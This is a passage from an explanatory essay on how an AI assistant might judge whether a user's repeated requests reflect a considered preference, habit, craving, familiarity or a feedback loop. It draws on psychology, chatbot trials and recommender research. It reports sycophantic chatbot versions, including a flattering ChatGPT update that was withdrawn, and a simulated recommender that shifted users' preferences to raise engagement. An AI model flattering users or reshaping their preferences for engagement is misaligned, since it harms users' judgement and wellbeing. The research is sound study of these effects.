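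Biased thoughts can also produce especially durable judgements. Cárdaba and colleagues describe studies by Duane Wegener, Jason Clark and Petty in which people used group stereotypes to judge individuals. Judgements made with a lot of thought were as extreme as those made with little, but they were harder to change. Similarly, on subjects that arouse intense feeling, people who know more can process new information in a more biased way.

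A user might have spent months collecting reasons why harsh criticism is good for her, all from writers who also like it. Her preference would be elaborate and durable, and she could defend it fluently. But on Christman's account, it would still matter whether something had kept her from reflecting freely on the case against it, and the amount of thinking she has done can't show whether that happened.

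### Whether a better argument makes a difference

If considered and closed-minded preferences both last, an assistant could try to tell them apart by offering a weak counterargument and a stronger one. Suppose a user asks for blunt comments on her drafts. In one session, the assistant might say that most people appreciate a kind word. In another, it might point out that she has abandoned seven of her nine drafts since she began asking for blunt comments, compared with two of nine before. If her preference is considered, she has reason to treat these arguments differently. She could keep her request and still answer the second argument, for instance by saying that the seven drafts were not worth finishing.

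Experiments have tested parts of this idea. Psychologists have long judged how carefully people are thinking by how differently they react to strong and weak arguments. Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, a textbook figure, shows the results of a 1983 study by John Cacioppo and colleagues on a proposal for a comprehensive exam. Students with a high need for cognition favoured the exam more when the arguments for it were strong than when they were weak. Argument quality made less difference to students with a low need for cognition. This shows who was following the arguments, but not how anyone had come to hold an existing view.

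*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* is closer to the proposed test. The researchers labelled a message as strong or weak, and varied whether people believed they had argued against it or bolstered their own position. People who believed they had counterargued were more certain afterwards if the message was labelled strong, with an average rating of 6.9 compared with 6.4 for the weak label. For people who believed they had bolstered, both averages were about 6.6. So the label affected certainty only among people who believed they had engaged with the opposing case. But this experiment varied labels and people's impressions of their own thinking, and the attitudes themselves did not differ.

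The force of a single reply is a poor guide to the strength of the attitude behind it. *Attitude Strength: What's New?* (Petty, Siev and Briñol, 2023) reviews three changes in the field since the 1990s. First, researchers now see value in measuring each feature of strength both objectively and by asking people about it. Second, some persuasion techniques may work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. Third, people whose attitudes are weak or under challenge sometimes act more extremely to show or restore their certainty. A user who replies "Never soften anything again!" may be defending a settled conviction, or the argument may have shaken her.

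It is therefore better to compare her responses to the two arguments. The table uses invented figures and treats the two responses as independent. In it, "engages" means that the user's reply takes account of the argument's content.

| Source of the request | Engages with the strong argument | Engages with the weak one | Engages with only the strong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered preference | 60% | 10% | 54% |
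| Preference kept by avoiding challenges | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Whim | 60% | 50% | 30% |

If a user engages with only the strong argument, that favours a considered preference over an avoidant one by 6 to 1, but over a whim by only 1.8 to 1. If the user engages with neither argument, that favours avoidance by only 2.25 to 1, because people with good reasons don't always want to explain them to software. Ten identical requests can all but rule out a whim, but they do little to separate a considered preference from an avoidant one if both recur in nearly every session. An assistant would therefore need evidence from both repetition and the user's response to arguments.

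None of these experiments tested the whole idea by finding out how people had come to hold a strong attitude and then checking whether their responses to good and bad counterarguments revealed how. None took place in conversation with an AI assistant either. The test would also miss some cases, since a user who has spent months collecting one-sided reasons could answer a strong counterargument very skilfully.

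Someone also has to decide which argument is strong. Cárdaba and colleagues pretested their arguments and chose ones that mostly produced favourable thoughts. No such pretest exists for an argument about one woman's drafts. If the assistant relied on its own judgement, it might class a user as closed-minded merely because an argument it rated highly didn't impress her.

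## Habit and craving in repeated requests

A good argument can also fail to change a request because the request no longer depends on what the person thinks. *The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) showed how this can happen with popcorn. The researchers gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn, supposedly as part of a study about taste in films. Each box was randomly chosen to hold popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. After 15 minutes of trailers, people rated the popcorn and reported how often they ate it at the cinema. Another 60 people did the same in a nearby meeting room, but watched music videos instead of trailers.

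The stale popcorn averaged 2.7 on a seven-point scale and the fresh popcorn 3.6. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema disliked the stale kind as much as everyone else did. But in the cinema they ate about 63% of the box whether the popcorn was stale or fresh.

In a second experiment, 89 people ate in the cinema from a box whose handle kept one hand busy, so some had to eat with the hand they didn't normally use. The table gives the estimated effect of staleness on how much people ate, in percentage points of the box.

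| Popcorn habit | Cinema | Meeting room | Cinema, usual hand | Cinema, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 less | 11 less | 12 less | no difference |
| Moderate | 20 less | 17 less | 1 less | 6 less |
| Strong | 10 less | 23 less | 9 more | 13 less |

Away from the cinema, or with the wrong hand, people with strong habits started to eat according to taste. (People with weak habits ate so little with the wrong hand that staleness could hardly reduce it.)

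The claim that habitual eaters ate "the same amount" is less certain than it sounds, because it rests on differences of 10 and 9 points that were not statistically significant, and samples this small could hide a modest real difference. The 13-point drop with the other hand also narrowly missed significance. The better evidence is that in both experiments the effect of staleness depended on the combination of habit and circumstances. The researchers also recruited the meeting-room participants separately, through flyers, so the two rooms may have held different sorts of people. The second experiment avoids that problem because the researchers randomly assigned which hand each participant used.

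### How a cue produces a request

A cue is whatever sets off a habit. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit-Goal Interface*, give three examples: entering the place where the person usually performs the habit, finishing the action that usually comes before it, and meeting someone who is usually there. Neal and colleagues describe a study of habitual runners who saw words such as "gym" or "forest" too briefly to notice them. These words made running come to mind more easily, but words about the runners' own goals did not.

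For the user who asks for blunt criticism, pasting a draft into the text box might be a cue of this kind. If the habit is strong enough, she may type her usual request on a day when she would rather have encouragement, or long after harsh comments have stopped helping her.

A user who keeps asking for blunt comments may not know that a habit is responsible. Before the cinema experiments, 17 of 22 people in a pilot study said that they ate popcorn at the cinema because it tastes good. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood (2022) compared what predicted people's behaviour with how people explained it, using an online experiment on helping with 809 adults and a study of everyday coffee drinking among 112 American students. Habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood did, yet people's explanations emphasised the inner states. So if someone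 asks the user why she wants blunt comments, she may sincerely give a reason that has little to do with why she typed the request.

Some psychologists doubt that habits are so independent of goals. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a commentary on a 2022 review by Wood and others, argues that the review dismissed goal-directed explanations too easily. The cinema results don't entirely rule out such explanations. Habitual eaters were more likely than others to describe eating popcorn in abstract terms, such as being part of the movie experience, and someone with that goal might well put up with bad popcorn. But eating with the other hand, which shouldn't change the goal, seemed to make habitual eaters respond to taste.

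### The willing and the unwilling addict

Frankfurt's 1971 essay describes two addicts who take the same drug equally often but have opposite attitudes to taking it. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to take it. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, but he always acts on the craving. The willing addict is glad to take the drug and would try to restore his craving if it began to fade. On the higher-order account, only the willing addict endorses his desire.

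A record of doses would look the same for the willing and the unwilling addict. If each takes the drug on 99% of days, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand days of records wouldn't change the odds of which man they describe. A missed day wouldn't identify him either, because the unwilling addict may have resisted or the willing one may have run out of the drug. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know what each man does about the craving itself.

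People can also want the habits they have. Wood (2017), in *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, argues that habits work alongside goals and help people regulate themselves and reach long-term aims. Someone who hopes to keep running through the winter has good reason to want a habit that doesn't depend on how she feels on a wet day. Acting regardless of current motives is unhelpful when the popcorn is stale, but it helps her keep running. Bratman expects a policy to resist passing preferences in a similar way.

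Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows that it recently closed for renovations. When he realises his mistake, he heads for another door. His habit had served a goal, and once he noticed that it no longer did, he acted on the goal instead. We would similarly expect a user who endorses her habit of asking for bluntness to stop asking for it once she notices that it no longer serves her goal.

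The habitual popcorn eaters kept eating even though they could tell that the popcorn was bad. But nobody asked whether they wished they had stopped, so the experiments show that habit can override taste, not that it can override what a person endorses.

### Wanting more and liking less

People can act out of habit without much desire, whereas a craving is a strong form of wanting. People usually want something more when they like it more, but with drugs or gambling they can keep wanting an experience that they like less and less.

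Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether chatbots can have this effect. They enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A comparison group of 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

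The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was by adding a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity while it wrote. At the warm end, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while at the cold end it was formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or British policy, and whether the chatbot had summaries of their earlier chats.

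The table compares the warm settings with the cold ones in the four-week trial. Ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 on average | Gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | Gap stayed about the same |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm settings |
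| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm settings |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 at the end | Adjusted for intentions at the start |

The warm chatbot had no discernible effect on loneliness, social connection, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing. It lifted people's mood slightly more than the cold one right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. The moderately warm setting, rather than the warmest, scored highest for both appeal and attachment.

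Kirk and colleagues interpret the results as wanting that persists while liking declines. Liking did decline, but only slightly. Ratings of the warm chatbot fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points in all, while ratings of the cold one rose by 0.19 points a session. So roughly half of the narrowing in the gap between them came from people liking the cold chatbot more.

The evidence for wanting is also indirect. The main measure was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People can be sad about an ending without craving anything. Their behaviour provided some supporting evidence. When offered the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time, 44% of people accepted, and the odds of accepting were twice as high as after a single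 session. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month or a single session, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting move in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's trend. About 45% came to like and want the chatbot more, and 23% came to want it more but like it less. They estimated that for every 23 people given the warm settings, one extra person fell into the second group. The estimate was one in 11 for emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, compared with non-emotional conversations with a chatbot that wasn't warm.

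This trial can't show whether people would have come back without payment, because the researchers paid them to attend. The researchers also didn't ask them whether they endorsed wanting to come back. People can also come to like something less and still endorse it. A user may enjoy blunt comments less each month but still think they are worth having because they improve her drafts.

Access to past chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, although they did notice it. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose chatbot had the summaries gave an average rating of 84, compared with 33 for the rest. Even without summaries, a warm chatbot seemed to remember more than a cold one, which may partly explain why real memory added so little.

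### Asking again for reassurance

Some people go back to a chatbot to settle a worry that soon returns. Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes a patient in her mid-twenties with anxiety and depression, called Hailey in the report. Over two years, Hailey came to ask ChatGPT how her emails sounded, what a boyfriend's messages meant and whether graduate schools would accept her. She used it several times a day during applications or a breakup, but could go for days without it when life was calmer. She knew that asking about her chances of admission made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop.

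One of Hailey's requests was very like our user's. She knew about sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with the user against accuracy or good judgement, so she told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers and to tell her "straight up". Then she asked whether it was just saying that. She found replies more credible when they began by warning her that they would be hard to read. Counting her requests would have shown a steady preference for candour, but she seems to have wanted candour largely because it made reassurance easier to believe.

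Hailey is one patient, and her case can't show that ChatGPT caused her difficulties. The same pattern seems to occur among people with obsessive compulsive disorder (OCD), who have distressing intrusive thoughts and repeat certain acts, called compulsions, to relieve the distress. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from an OCD forum on Reddit. In 31 of them, people described compulsions involving AI, such as asking it for reassurance, confessing to it, or having it make decisions. Many of these people asked how to stop. One knew that asking ChatGPT was a bad idea and wanted to quit, but kept asking, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

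Another person defended the practice because reassurance from AI always ended the spiral. Barkhuff points out that the relief is often temporary and that compulsions tend to make OCD worse over time. That is a reason to think this person was mistaken, but people can endorse things that are bad for them. The posts came from a keyword search of a single forum, so they don't show how common either attitude is.

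The International OCD Foundation's *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (2026) cites a study suggesting that people are more likely to seek reassurance online when they feel ashamed or fear judgement, and from other people when they want emotional support. Someone may be ashamed of the thought that frightens her but have no objection to asking about it, so her shame doesn't show that she disowns the request.

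A chatbot can keep answering the same question long after friends and relatives would tire of it. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, therefore argue that clinicians should judge a patient's AI use by its function and not by the hours spent. They propose recording how often a patient uses AI but leaving it out of the severity score. They say their case would weaken if frequency predicted patients' outcomes better than function does. No study has yet tested their central claim, that reassurance from AI interferes with what patients learn in therapy by tolerating uncertainty.

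There is also little longer-term evidence. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a three-year account of one person's use of ChatGPT during panic attacks, notes that researchers have rarely followed such use across repeated episodes. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, states that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

### Whether coming back shows value

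Companies that recommend videos or articles also need to tell impulse from value. Time spent is a poor guide, because people can keep scrolling long after they have stopped getting anything out of it. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, proposed looking at return visits instead. They assumed that a visit driven by impulse makes another one likelier for a short time, and that a useful visit does so for longer. In simplified form, each past visit adds two effects to the rate at which a person comes back:

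impulse effect = a₁ × b₁ × e^(−b₁ × time since the visit)

value effect = a₂ × b₂ × e^(−b₂ × time since the visit)

Here a is the number of extra visits that each effect directly triggers in the long run, and b is how quickly the effect fades. Suppose time is in days, a is 0.3 for both effects, and b is 4 for impulse (b₁) and 1 for value (b₂). Immediately after a visit, impulse adds 1.2 visits a day and value adds 0.3. A day later, impulse adds about 0.02 and value about 0.11. Someone who returns within minutes is therefore more likely to be acting on impulse, and someone who returns the next day is more likely to have found the last visit useful.

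Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits can separate the two effects. They tested the method only on simulated users, and it failed to recover what those users valued when both effects faded at the same speed. They also left long-term addictive behaviour out of the model.

That omission matters a great deal for chatbots. The method identifies a fast effect and a slow one and treats the slow one as value, so it will count a craving as value if the craving outlasts the benefit. Hailey kept coming back for months to ask about her applications, and asking made her feel worse.

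OpenAI relied on a similar idea in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company says it cares less about time spent than about whether people get what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly because, it says, returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

OpenAI's experience in spring 2025 is a reason for doubt. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes tests of a version called HH internally. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered users and was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released a noticeably more sycophantic update on 25 April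 and began to withdraw it three days later.

Return visits and time spent are not independent evidence either. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that people on a content platform came back sooner after longer sessions. The median gap between sessions was about 2.7 hours when the researchers divided sessions at 20 minutes. This doesn't show that long sessions cause people to return, since keen users may both stay longer and return sooner.

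What people return to may be more informative. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) singles out visits in which Pinterest users go back to something they saved, such as a ramen recipe, and argues that this suggests satisfaction. Someone who looks up a saved recipe days later is at least acting on an earlier choice, which is closer to following a plan than opening the app twice is. But more active users may go back sooner, whatever they think of what they saved.

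Later work has added people's own judgements. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives each item one score for enrichment, its value to the person, and another for temptation, its immediate pull. Choices and ratings are both weighted averages of these scores, but enrichment has more weight in ratings. Suppose candid comments score 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and flattering ones score 4 and 9. If enrichment has a weight of 0.3 in choices, flattery scores 7.5 and candour 3.8. If it has a weight of 0.8 in ratings, candour scores 6.8 and flattery 5. A user could then choose flattery every time while always rating candour higher.

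Anwar and colleagues plausibly assume that ratings are more reflective than choices, but this is not guaranteed. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warm chatbot as far more engaging than the cold one after their first session, but much of that advantage had disappeared a month later. Behaviour can also understate a preference. One of the recommendation researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months and later watched it on a 15-hour flight.

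### Cues, lost benefits and attempts to stop

Suppose the user moves to a new writing program, forgets to ask for bluntness and gets gentle comments. If she never notices the difference, her old request was probably little more than a habit. If she finds the comments too soft and asks for harsher ones, her habit served something she still wants, like the professor who finds another door. Changing the program would not have helped in Hailey's case, because her cue was uncertainty, which she would have felt in the new program too.

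A request that persists after its benefit has gone is also informative, provided the person knows the benefit has gone. A user who keeps asking for blunt comments because she wrongly believes they improve her drafts may still endorse the request. Hailey, by contrast, knew when she asked about her applications that the answers were making her feel worse.

Attempts to stop are more direct evidence, because they show what a person thinks of her own desire. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given month 5% of people who endorse a request try to give it up, and 50% of people who don't endorse it do. An attempt is then 10 times as likely from someone who doesn't endorse the request as from someone who does. A month without an attempt is only 1.9 times as likely from someone who endorses it, because people who are resigned to a desire, or have never thought about it, don't try to stop either.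 The reason for an attempt also matters. One person on the OCD forum wanted to delete confessions to ChatGPT because of privacy worries, but said that confessing had helped a lot.

Other people can easily miss the struggle. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm and counted use as compulsive if people had lost some control over it and either put it ahead of other activities or continued despite recognising the harm. Compulsive use appeared in 20 of the 95 reports that people made about themselves, but in only 4 of the 90 about someone else. Hailey told her therapist that she was worried about becoming dependent on ChatGPT, but a log of her chats might have contained only her requests.

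## Preferences produced by exposure and repeated statement

A person can repeat a request out of habit without any change in what she likes. Repetition can also change what she likes, so someone who barely cared about blunt comments in her first session may really prefer them by her tenth. Reading many blunt comments may make her like them more, or repeatedly saying that she wants them may make her surer that she does.

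### Liking what is familiar

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough to make people like it more. "Mere" exposure means only that the person can perceive the thing, whether or not she gets a reward from it or hears an argument for it.

Some of the evidence was correlational. High-school students in the American Midwest liked roses more than cowslips, and they generally preferred flowers whose names appeared more often in print. But the word "rose" may appear often because people like roses. A user's records are ambiguous in the same way, since she reads many blunt comments partly because she asks for them.

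Zajonc therefore ran experiments in which he controlled the exposure. In one, 72 people practised pronouncing 12 invented words, seeing each word 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. He then told them the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, how good or bad the meanings were. Different people saw different words most often, so no word had an advantage. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 tries. Practice might have made the words easier to say, so in a second experiment people just looked at Chinese-like characters for about two seconds at a time. All but one of the characters showed the same effect.

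Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 exposure to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. For a word that someone has already met 1,000 times, ten more encounters would add less than half a per cent of that amount. Zajonc used this to explain why another team found no effect with ordinary English words.

*A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found an inverted U, in which liking rises with exposure, levels off and then falls. Liking therefore apparently does not follow a logarithmic curve, which would keep rising. The inverted U appeared for everything people looked at, but not for sounds. The Psychologist also describes a study that found no mere exposure effect for faces, perhaps because people are reluctant to say that they dislike someone on looks alone.

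A style of criticism is much more complex than a meaningless character, so these experiments can't show how much exposure would change anyone's liking for it. If the same curve applies, exposure should matter most in a user's first few sessions, while the style is new to her. Her liking might then still be rising after ten sessions, before she tires of the style.

### Saying it again

Stating a preference can also strengthen it, in several steps. The first step is that the person can report the attitude faster. In *Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression*, Powell and Fazio (1984) had people state their attitudes to various issues zero, one, three or six times on a survey, then timed their answers to a further question about each issue. People answered faster the more often they had stated an attitude, and the first statements made the most difference.

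Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, also found that repetition made answers faster, but the gain was not concentrated in the first statements. The 150 students answered about 0.13 seconds faster on issues they had already judged six times than on issues they had not yet judged. The advantage disappeared in a second round of timed questions immediately afterwards, perhaps because the students had just answered a question about every issue.

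Retrieving an attitude quickly can then make people more certain of it. In *From repetition to conviction*, Holland, Verplanken and van Knippenberg (2003) asked people to express their attitudes either once or repeatedly. Those who repeated their attitudes could retrieve them more easily and felt more committed to them. The commitment measure covered how certain they were and how unlikely they thought they were to change their minds. The analysis supported the idea that people infer their commitment from how easily a view comes to mind. But repetition did not affect how important the attitude seemed to them or how central it was to their values and sense of self, both of which are closer to endorsement than certainty is.

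*Values and attitude certainty* (2022) describes a 2007 study by Petrocelli and colleagues that separated two kinds of certainty, clarity (the sense of knowing what one's attitude is) and correctness (the sense that the attitude is right). Repeating an attitude increased clarity but not correctness. In a 2018 study, being listened to had the same effect. An attentive assistant might therefore make a user clearer that she wants blunt comments but no surer that she is right to want them.

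Repeatedly stating an attitude can also make it more extreme. Powell and Fazio had found no such effect, but their participants had answered on numbered scales each time and may have remembered roughly which number they chose. Downing and colleagues had half of their students judge issues by choosing between two words, such as "good" and "bad", and the other half use a nine-point scale. All the students then gave a final rating on a 29-point scale. Those who had chosen between words gave more extreme final ratings on the issues they had judged more often, but those who had used the nine-point scale did not.

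Forcing neutral people to pick a side could have caused this, so in a second experiment 61 students said aloud, in their own words, how they felt about each issue, and could say that they didn't feel much either way. Their final ratings averaged 9.1 points from the middle of the scale, out of a possible 14, on issues they had spoken about five times, compared with 8.0 on issues they had not spoken about. The spoken answers also tended to become more extreme and less detailed with repetition, although neither trend quite reached statistical significance.

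Repeating a judgement can exaggerate it even when nobody has a stake in it. In the third experiment, students repeatedly named the colours of Chinese characters in shades from red through purple to blue. They later remembered the characters they had seen most often as closer to pure red or pure blue. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, repeated this task and found that frequent judgements made people more confident, but made their answers more extreme only when they used a numbered scale, not when they picked from actual shades of colour. Some of the exaggeration may therefore come from people choosing a higher number to express confidence.

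The user who asks for blunt criticism could go through all of these steps without reconsidering anything. In her first session she might write, "Please be blunt, but do tell me if a scene works." By the tenth she might just write, "Be blunt." If the assistant then asked how sure she was, she would probably answer faster and more firmly than on the first day. Her preference may really have become stronger. Berger (1989) found that attitudes formed from repeated advertisements came to mind more easily, felt more certain and predicted behaviour better than attitudes formed from a single advertisement.

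Her certainty in the tenth session is also weaker evidence that she endorses the request than it would have been in the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people who endorse a request say at the outset that they are sure of it, and 50% of people who don't endorse it say the same. Being sure at the outset then favours endorsement by 1.6 to 1. If ten repetitions raise those shares to 85% and 70%, the ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1. It is unclear how long such an effect would last, because Downing's students made all their statements in one sitting and the researchers expected the effects to fade.

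### Choosing AI after talking to it

Experiments with chatbots have tested whether experience changes a more consequential preference, the choice of whom to confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant, a stranger. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of these choices. After a five-minute text conversation, people said which kind of partner they would prefer in future. The table covers the 944 people in the analysis, and the "before" figures come from the group sizes Shi and colleagues report.

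| Assigned partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

People who had talked to the AI were much more likely to choose AI afterwards than people who had talked to a stranger, whether they had originally wanted AI or a person. But most of the gap seems to come from people who became more willing to talk to a stranger after doing so. This before-and-after comparison is rough, because the first question was about one experience and the second was about future ones.

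An answer given right after a conversation may not last, so Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. The 981 people in the analysis used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI and, separately, whether they would choose to do so with a person.

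| Topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The preference for AI was therefore still present after a month of use. But the final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so the trial can't show whether the preference would last through a month without the chatbot. The trial also recorded only what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to.

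Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, studied 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot in 12 sessions, while a comparison group used no chatbot. One version of the chatbot affirmed the user's views, another stayed neutral and a third challenged them. The dilemmas involved actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that agreement might do some harm.

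People generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Feeling understood by the chatbot statistically explained more than half of the difference, while feeling more certain did not help explain it. People also felt more understood as the sessions went on, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

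The sycophantic group ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. A preference for AI can therefore grow partly because interacting with people has come to seem worse.

### Whether people are learning what suits them

These results also have a more favourable reading. Someone who has never confided in a chatbot has little basis for a view about it, and a conversation gives her some. If she finds that it helps, her new preference is better informed than her old one. The same applies to a user who tries blunt comments and sees her drafts improve.

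Shi and colleagues found some support for this reading. After five minutes with the AI, people thought it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. People who talked to a stranger also found the stranger less judgemental than expected, but those who had asked for a human got less emotional support than they had hoped. Familiarity alone should have made everything about a partner look better, so these mixed results look more like learning. In the month-long trial, people who discussed non-personal topics became as used to ChatGPT as the other groups did, but no keener to confide in it. But they did not become used to confiding in it, so familiarity with that activity could still explain part of the change in the other groups.

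Repetition isn't needed to explain the appeal of sycophancy either. In a test by Ibrahim and colleagues, another 500 people tried all three versions of the chatbot and had three exchanges with each. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. The order in which they tried the versions had no detectable effect.

To separate learning from familiarity, researchers would need to vary how useful something is while keeping exposure the same. To separate both from repeated statement, they would also need to give some people blunt comments without making them keep asking. The table shows what we would expect for our user if each explanation were the only one that applied.

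| Measurement | Learning | Exposure | Repeated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for bluntness, if the comments catch only trivial faults | Doesn't grow | Grows | Grows |
| Liking for bluntness, if she chooses it once in a settings menu | Grows if it helps | Grows | Doesn't grow |
| Her predictions of which comments will improve a draft | Become more accurate | Don't improve | Don't improve |

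These measurements would work best with an assistant that did not adapt to her in the meantime, and with separate questions about how much she enjoys the comments and how much she wants more of them. The last row matters most, because people can learn one thing about an assistant and assume another. Participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot for three weeks found its advice more helpful than the neutral group found theirs, but the advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people, according to an analysis of the conversations. They may have learned correctly that the chatbot made them feel understood, without learning whether its advice was good.

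## Systems that learn from choices they have influenced

An assistant that adapts to its user can create a feedback loop that makes her look consistent. It infers a preference from something she chose and offers her more options that match it. She chooses from those options, and the assistant counts her choice as further evidence of the preference. An assistant's stored notes or a video site's ranking algorithm can drive such a loop.

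### A chance choice that becomes a record

Suppose a user has no preference between blunt and gentle comments on her draft. In each session the assistant shows her a menu of sample comments, and she picks one at random. The first menu has one blunt sample and one gentle one. Whichever style she picks, the assistant adds two more samples of that style to the next menu.

If her first pick happens to be blunt, the second menu has three blunt samples and one gentle one, so she has a 75% chance of picking blunt again. If she does, the third menu is five to one and the chance rises to 83%. The table shows how lopsided her ten picks would be, compared with those of a user whose menu always has one sample of each style.

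| Picks of the more common style, out of ten | Menu that adapts | Menu that stays even |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 54% | 2% |
| 7 or 8 | 28% | 32% |
| 5 or 6 | 18% | 66% |

With the adapting menu, more than half of these indifferent users would seem to have a firm preference. Someone who endorses bluntness and picks it 90% of the time, whatever the menu, would make ten blunt picks in a row 35% of the time. An indifferent user with the adapting menu would do so 18% of the time. Ten blunt picks therefore favour endorsement over indifference by only 2 to 1, compared with 357 to 1 if the menu stays even.

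### A changed user or a changed menu

The user in this example never changes. Suppose instead that the menu stays even and her taste changes, perhaps because reading blunt comments makes her like them. Her chance of picking blunt again is 75% after one blunt pick, 83% after two, and so on. Her picks would follow the same probabilities as before, so a log of her picks alone would not reveal whether she or the menu had changed.

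The difference matters because only the second user has a preference, which she may or may not endorse. An assistant could tell the two apart by going back to an even menu. After ten blunt picks, the first user, who has not changed, would still pick blunt half the time, while the second would pick it about 95% of the time. Four more blunt picks would be over 13 times as likely from a user who had changed. Logging the menus would also help, since an indifferent user picks each style only as often as the menu offers it.

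### A recommender that gains by changing its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender that could change its users' preferences. The simulated users' preferences drifted towards the content they expected to see. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so the recommender could increase engagement by moving everyone towards those preferences.

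The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement with the next item and another to maximise it over the long term. They used three standards to score the items users picked: the users' preferences at the time, their starting preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained a second long-term recommender to do well by all three at once.

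| Preferences used for scoring | Next item only | Long-term | Long-term, all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender scored best when judged by the preferences users had at the time, but it had helped to produce those preferences. Its items had about zero value when judged by the users' starting preferences. The recommender in the last column got somewhat less engagement but kept users' preferences much closer to where they started.

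Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation that rewarded manipulation, and they noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. The simulation therefore shows how the incentive could work. Later experiments have tested parts of the loop on real people.

### People who learn from a biased AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a feedback loop in stages. First, 50 people looked at arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified arrays as "more sad" 65% of the time.

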